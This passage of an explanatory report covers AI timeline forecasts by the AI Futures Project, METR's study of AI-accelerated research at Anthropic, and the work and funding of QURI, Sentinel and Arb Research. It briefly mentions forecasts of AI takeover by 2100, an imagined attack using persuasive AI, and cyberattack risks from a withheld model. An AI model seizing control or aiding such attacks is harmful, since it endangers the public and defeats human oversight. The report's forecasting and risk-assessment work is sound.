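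Lifland had not fully trusted the model. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records his later view that 2030 looked closer to right. This is some evidence in favor of the judgment that Samotsvety's members relied on, though he could have been right to distrust the model and still wrong about the date.

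In December 2025 the team released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The model ties time horizons to effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency, because the team expects growth in chips and staff to slow if AGI does not arrive soon. Lifland now put 90% weight on faster-than-exponential growth, but spread that weight across a wide range of possible strengths.

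The new model also makes the conditions for an intelligence explosion explicit. It concentrates on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Suppose that every tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by M factors of ten, through better taste, and that the next tenfold gain requires accumulated research to grow by β factors of ten. If R is accumulated research and the supply of chips is fixed, then

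dR/dt ∝ R^(M/β)

When M equals β, growth is exponential. When M is larger, progress keeps accelerating, and when it is smaller, diminishing returns slow progress. The authors estimate β from the history of AI progress. Their estimate of M is based partly on surveys about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, so it is much less certain than it appears in the equation.

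### Keeping score

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual events. They estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
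| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

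The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that the speedup AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. A member of the scenario's team replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the forecast. The objection is still strong, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating research, and revenue can grow for many other reasons.

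### Lifland's changing forecasts

Over the two years to early 2026, Lifland moved his dates forward, then back, and has since moved them forward again. The model's front page first displayed his numbers, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, so the site now displays Kokotajlo's. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

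| Date of forecast | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI in the mid-2030s |
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | Superhuman coder in 2030, AGI in about 2031 |
| December 2025 (AI Futures Model) | Automated Coder in early 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2030, AGI in about 2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, a forecast shared by all the authors |

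The forecasts moved later between April and December 2025 by more than the dates suggest, because the Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Lifland's December medians for Automated Coder and AGI were also about three years apart, even though his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The gap between the medians is larger because each distribution includes a small chance of a very long wait, which pushes the later median back.

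*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the move in April. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measure that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with that trend. Lifland cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Sales of AI coding tools were also growing very fast.

By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody could say what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how much faster AI makes software engineers).

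For the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo used three numbers: a current speed-up of 2 times, a required speed-up of 20 times, and five months for the speed-up's excess over 1 to double. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of current uplift, and the evidence on that conflicted badly. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which was probably an underestimate, while an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4 times.

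All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence in Lifland's case, because he had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow them.

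### The November 2026 update

Three months later the authors changed their minds sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and staff surveys, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

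Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This estimate puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

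All six authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

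The authors ran several calculations with the new estimate:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027.

The dates agree fairly well, but several of the calculations depend on the same report. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Applying the same 80% share to 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3 times. METR also reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders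 cannot check it.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later became doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself speed up progress about 1.24 times, according to a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

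Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was a loss of 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so that figure excludes the speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

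*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the original AI 2027 scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's projected time horizons were more than 100 times longer than those the two companies measured on their own work. This is strong evidence against the claim that time horizons on tidy benchmark tasks carry over to messy real ones. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic and the forecasters had by then come to rely on other measures.

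Google DeepMind provides the clearest contrast with Anthropic. It published results on automating its own research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Tadepalli finds them closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's picture of Anthropic. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, or the companies may be measuring different things. Yet Google DeepMind's latest public models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Tadepalli takes as evidence that help from AI does not yet decide who leads. This evidence is limited because, as Tadepalli concedes, Google DeepMind's unreleased models probably still lag.

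Other commentators accept much of the update but not the full conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Tadepalli adds that METR's report offers no evidence on whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else.

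The case for a marked acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, but the case for 2027 is much weaker because it requires METR's central estimate to be about right, AI to be the main cause, and the acceleration to continue. Before this change, the authors had lengthened their timelines during 2025 and shortened them twice in 2026, so another large revision would not be surprising. Unlike Samotsvety's forecast of takeover by 2100, this one will be tested within about a year.

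### From forecasts to recommendations

The November update also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For the terms, it points to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project published earlier in 2026 with Larsen as lead author. AI 2027 was meant to predict what would happen, while the newer scenario illustrates what the project recommends to American policymakers. Before its release, Lifland told AXRP that it would show the US government acting as its authors hoped and would work through the rules an agreement would need. The project now also uses its forecasts to argue for its own policy, so readers have more reason to check the assumptions behind them.

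The AI Futures Project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, and from a major individual donor it does not name. Smaller donations and grants make up the rest. The project does not give amounts.

Lifland also co-founded Sage and still advises it. Sage builds the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models work together on open-ended goals.

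## QURI, Sentinel and Arb Research: what they do and who pays

Sempere worked at QURI and then on Sentinel, and Yagudin ran Arb Research, a consultancy, with Gavin Leech. The three organizations share people with Samotsvety but are separate from it. On its list of projects, Samotsvety credits QURI with Metaforecast and Squiggle, and Arb with a widely read comparison of forecasters with experts.

### QURI

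Ozzie Gooen founded QURI in 2019 to build software that would help researchers reason about uncertain questions. It was always small. Sempere was a full-time researcher there for a few years, and Slava Matyuhin later worked full time on Squiggle. By its last year Gooen was doing most of the work. In 2026 QURI announced that it was moving into maintenance mode because Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Gooen remains president of the board, but QURI has no full-time staff and plans no new research.

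Metaforecast was a search engine for forecasts. Someone who wanted to know the chance of a war over Taiwan could search many forecasting platforms at once and compare the answers, but still had to check how each platform had worded its question. Metaforecast stopped working some time ago, and QURI is now formally closing it.

Squiggle, which QURI will keep running, is a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. QURI's launch post for Squiggle estimates the number of piano tuners in New York City. A shortened version takes three lines:

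```
people = 8.1M to 8.4M
pianosPerPerson = 0.002 to 0.01
people * pianosPerPerson / (2k to 50k)
```

The first line means the user is 90% confident that the city has between 8.1 and 8.4 million people. The second gives the number of pianos per person, and the third divides the total number of pianos by the number each tuner looks after. Squiggle treats each range as a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. With these made-up inputs, the median is about 3.7 tuners and the 90% range runs from roughly 0.6 to 22. Combining the most extreme values would give 0.3 to 42, which is too wide because the three guesses are unlikely to all push the answer far in the same direction.

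Unlike more powerful statistical languages, Squiggle can't automatically revise an estimate when new data arrive. At launch, QURI also warned that Squiggle likely had mathematical bugs and told users to check important numbers with other software. QURI wanted the code to be easy to read and audit because many effective altruists publish estimates of this kind.

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund, an early user of Squiggle, had begun experimenting with it to estimate the value of its grants. By June 2022 the Future Fund had given QURI $200,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $650,000, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. Gooen also names the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several independent donors as funders. He doesn't give their amounts, but says QURI has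 enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance.

### Sentinel

Sempere started Sentinel in early 2024 with Rai Sur, a software engineer who had co-founded a cryptocurrency company. They argued that much work to prevent existential catastrophe depends on theories that are rarely tested against events, while good forecasters have a proven record of predicting events a few months ahead. Sentinel therefore tries to spot a catastrophe as it begins. All four of its original forecasters belonged to Samotsvety, whose record is mostly on short-term questions.

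Sentinel produces its weekly brief in three stages:

1. Software collects millions of news items a week.
2. Language models pick out the items that deserve attention first.
3. Forecasters assess the remaining items and estimate the probability of related events.

Sentinel also tracks threats discussed on Twitter and Reddit. Its weekly brief summarizes developments in geopolitics, technology and the economy, and usually gives both a combined forecast and the range of individual forecasts. In March 2025, for example, *Sentinel's Global Risks Weekly Roundup #11/2025* (Sempere, belikewater and colleagues, 2025) set the overall alert status at "Greenish". It gave a 48% chance of a 30-day ceasefire in Ukraine within six months, with individual forecasts from 35% to 70%, and noted that the betting site Polymarket had a higher figure.

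The range of forecasts can be more informative than the average. In April 2026 the forecasters considered a plan by some US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. On average, they put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 1.6% if the plan didn't take effect and 2% if it did, but one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%.

#### A warning about AI and cyberattacks

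The same brief, which Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, published on 20 April, contained a warning about AI. Anthropic had decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and its chief executive had just met White House officials. The Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system, and German banks were examining the risks from Mythos. Sentinel's forecasters estimated the damage that cyberattacks might do over the following year:

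| Event by 20 April 2027 | Combined forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or campaign causes over $15 billion in damage | 14% | 5–25% |
| An attack makes the S&P 500 share index fall at least 27% within ten trading days | 1.6% | About 1–3% |
| Damage that forecasters think has a 5% chance of being exceeded | $78 billion | $10–300 billion |

The forecasters pointed to three email worms from the early 2000s that had caused at least $15 billion in damage. Three such attacks in about 25 years would imply a yearly chance of about 11%, so 14% is only a modest increase. But all three occurred within a few years, when email was newly popular, and a base rate from the years since would be lower. Compared with that lower rate, 14% would mean the forecasters were already allowing for a substantial effect from AI.

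The first forecast stays open until April 2027. Its Brier score will be 0.02 if no such attack happens and 0.74 if one does. Neither result would show much by itself, because an event with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven. Sentinel has made hundreds of forecasts with deadlines, which together could be a good test, but nobody appears to have published a score for the whole set. A score also wouldn't measure how well Sentinel notices important threats before others do, which is part of its job. Measuring that would require a record of missed events and false alarms.

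#### The October 2024 catastrophe estimates

Samotsvety counted only direct deaths when it estimated which catastrophes might kill more than a million people in a single year. Where the seven forecasters had a good statistical model, they used its estimate. For risks that depended more on judgment, they combined their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

One event could count in several categories, so adding their probabilities wouldn't give the total chance of a catastrophe. If a country used a biological weapon designed by AI during a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The AI category is broad, since AI need not act on its own or have its own goals, but it leaves out an AI takeover that doesn't kill a million people in one year. So an estimate for this category can't confirm or contradict Samotsvety's 25% for takeover by 2100.

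Sentinel sets its priorities by considering how likely a catastrophe is, whether it would give any warning, and whether a small group could do anything about it. Sentinel concentrates on dangers that emerge quickly, when a few days' notice might matter.

#### The emergency response team

Sempere and Sur wanted Sentinel to act on its warnings. If an organization existed to handle an emergency, a reserve team would alert it and persuade it to move faster. If none existed, the team would do the work itself until someone better placed took over. Their main model was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that called pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic and built a better map of vaccine supplies than the authorities had.

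In one imagined emergency, an attacker uses highly persuasive AI, perhaps to make people flee a city as a distraction from another operation. Sentinel's forecasters would look for small trials of the technique. The response team would then find out whether software could detect the messages and, if so, pay engineers to build it and put it on a public website. The team would also try to trace the computers involved.

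The founders admitted that the response side was unproven, and some early sceptics advised them to stick to forecasting. The plan has made little visible progress. The team had ten members in mid-2024, and Sempere and Sur hoped to recruit at least twenty. Sentinel now lists nine, including Leech and Sempere. It describes the team as "somewhat inactive" and says it may need someone to lead emergency response.

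Sentinel raised its first $10,000 in March 2024 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. By July it had another $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders then sought about $350,000 to cover a year, of which only $50,000 before overheads would go to the forecasting team. By 2025 they had secured $700,000 towards a planned budget of $1.6 million. There appears to be no public list of who gave the $700,000.

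### Arb Research

Arb does research, reviews and forecasts to order. It described itself as new in March 2022. Leech, its other founder, has a doctorate in AI. In its 2025 review, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, Arb reports finishing 37 projects that year with the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff. Most of its work is private, so the published projects are a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample.

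| Published work | Who asked or paid | Known payment |
|---|---|---|
| Review of forecasters and experts, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Amount unknown |
| Scoring of past futurists, 2022 | Holden Karnofsky | Unknown |
| One update of the AI safety review | Open Philanthropy | $5,000 |
| Study of AI benchmarks, 2026 | No client | Unpaid |

#### Are top forecasters better than experts?

Arb's best-known report examined a claim that had helped make superforecasters famous, that they beat American intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts had classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022; Leech posts as technicalities) found much weaker evidence than the claim implied. It expressed 99% confidence that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confidence that they beat simple statistical models, but few studies compared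 forecasters with experts at all.

The 30% figure came from a study of 139 geopolitical questions. The result depended on how the researchers combined the forecasts:

- The best method for combining amateur forecasts clearly beat the intelligence analysts' internal prediction market.
- A prediction market of amateurs did about as well as the analysts' market.
- A simple average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

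The winning method gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this method after seeing how several had performed. A year later, in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin estimated that the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant.

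Even that comparison may not have tested expertise. One reader pointed out that analysts specialize, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered infectious diseases, and the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. The most accurate participants were experts who also had forecasting experience.

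Arb spent 2.1 person-weeks on the review. A reader noticed that the intelligence study had mixed a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary participants, so it could not show how superforecasters alone would have performed. Arb corrected its wording after the discussion, and Good Judgment confirmed the point several days later. Good Judgment also admitted that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion.

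The report suggested, with 40% confidence, that forecasting machine learning might require competent specialists more than generalists. If so, Samotsvety's contest record is weaker support for its AI forecasts. Yagudin co-wrote the report six months before he took part in Samotsvety's first AI exercise. The judgment was tentative and based on very little data about AI, but Lifland was making a similar argument by 2024.

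#### Scoring old predictions

Karnofsky wanted to know whether people could predict technology decades ahead, because his own arguments about AI depended on it. He asked Arb to score the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about the future and were not famous simply for having been right. Arb did the work in about eight weeks, according to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) concluded that the three had done about as well as one might expect of reasonably thoughtful people.

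The scoring involved a good deal of judgment. One reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. People reached orbit twelve years later, so Heinlein was right unless he meant something more ambitious by "space travel". The choice of writers may also have affected the results. Luu, a programmer and blogger, used a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and judged their overall record quite bad. He saw this as a reason to distrust plans based on forecasts for the distant future. Both exercises are limited evidence about modern AI forecasts, since few of the old predictions came with probabilities or a published model.

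#### AI safety research

Arb also provides information about the AI safety field itself. Every year since 2023, Leech has produced a "shallow review" of AI safety that summarizes what researchers are working on, which helps newcomers and funders understand the field. Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 towards one update, but it is unclear who paid for the other editions. Arb has also worked on how people train for and enter AI safety careers.

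In February 2026 Arb and its collaborators published *Semantic duplicates confound apparent AI progress*, which no client paid for. AI developers usually try to remove test questions from a model's training data, because a model that has seen the questions may score well without being more capable. Arb searched all the training data of OLMo 3, one of the few good models whose developers publish that data. Every question in one coding test, and 78% of those in another, had a counterpart in the data with essentially the same meaning.

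The usual filters detect matching strings of words, so they miss these near copies. Arb thinks the problem probably affects leading models to some extent, though nobody outside the companies can check. That matters for forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores, as the AI Futures Project did with time horizons. Some of the apparent progress could come from models seeing similar problems in training, but Arb has not yet measured how much.

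### Competition from AI forecasters

In 2026 all three organizations faced cheap competition from AI for part of their work. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. For $8, it read web pages for five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know the right answer for years, but the FutureSearch forecast was roughly what a client would have got from a human expert.

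By November, AI systems had matched or beaten top human forecasters on standard questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) contrasts these systems with teams of human superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A client who wants one probability for a clearly worded event now has little reason to hire such a team.

Sentinel's forecasts about wars, elections and markets by set dates are the most exposed to automation. Sentinel already uses language models to filter the news and could use them to produce more of its probabilities. People may still be better at noticing that an unfamiliar event matters and deciding what to ask about it. The emergency team also hoped to telephone officials or organize volunteers, which is different work from forecasting.

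Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI probably still trails the best humans on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the probability of another. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. Causal questions are harder still, because two events can occur together without one causing the other. The institute is testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

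Arb sells forecasts, but its best-known published work is reviews and experiments. An automated system that gives good probabilities may not detect that a famous study compared the wrong groups. Scoring old predictions looks easier to automate than that kind of review, and one researcher has had promising early results using language models to repeat parts of Arb's method.

AI changed the value of QURI's tools more than it changed the demand for forecasts. Gooen wrote that improving language models had altered the trade-offs around decision software and made him less sure that Squiggle could support a large company. He also felt constrained by what QURI could spend on computing. But QURI's money problems had other causes. Most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks, and Gooen notes that the two large funders interested in forecasting,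 the Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, both stopped fairly quickly.

AI systems cannot yet reliably forecast AI progress, the subject for which Samotsvety is best known. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Alexander reports that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that the errors show a general failure.
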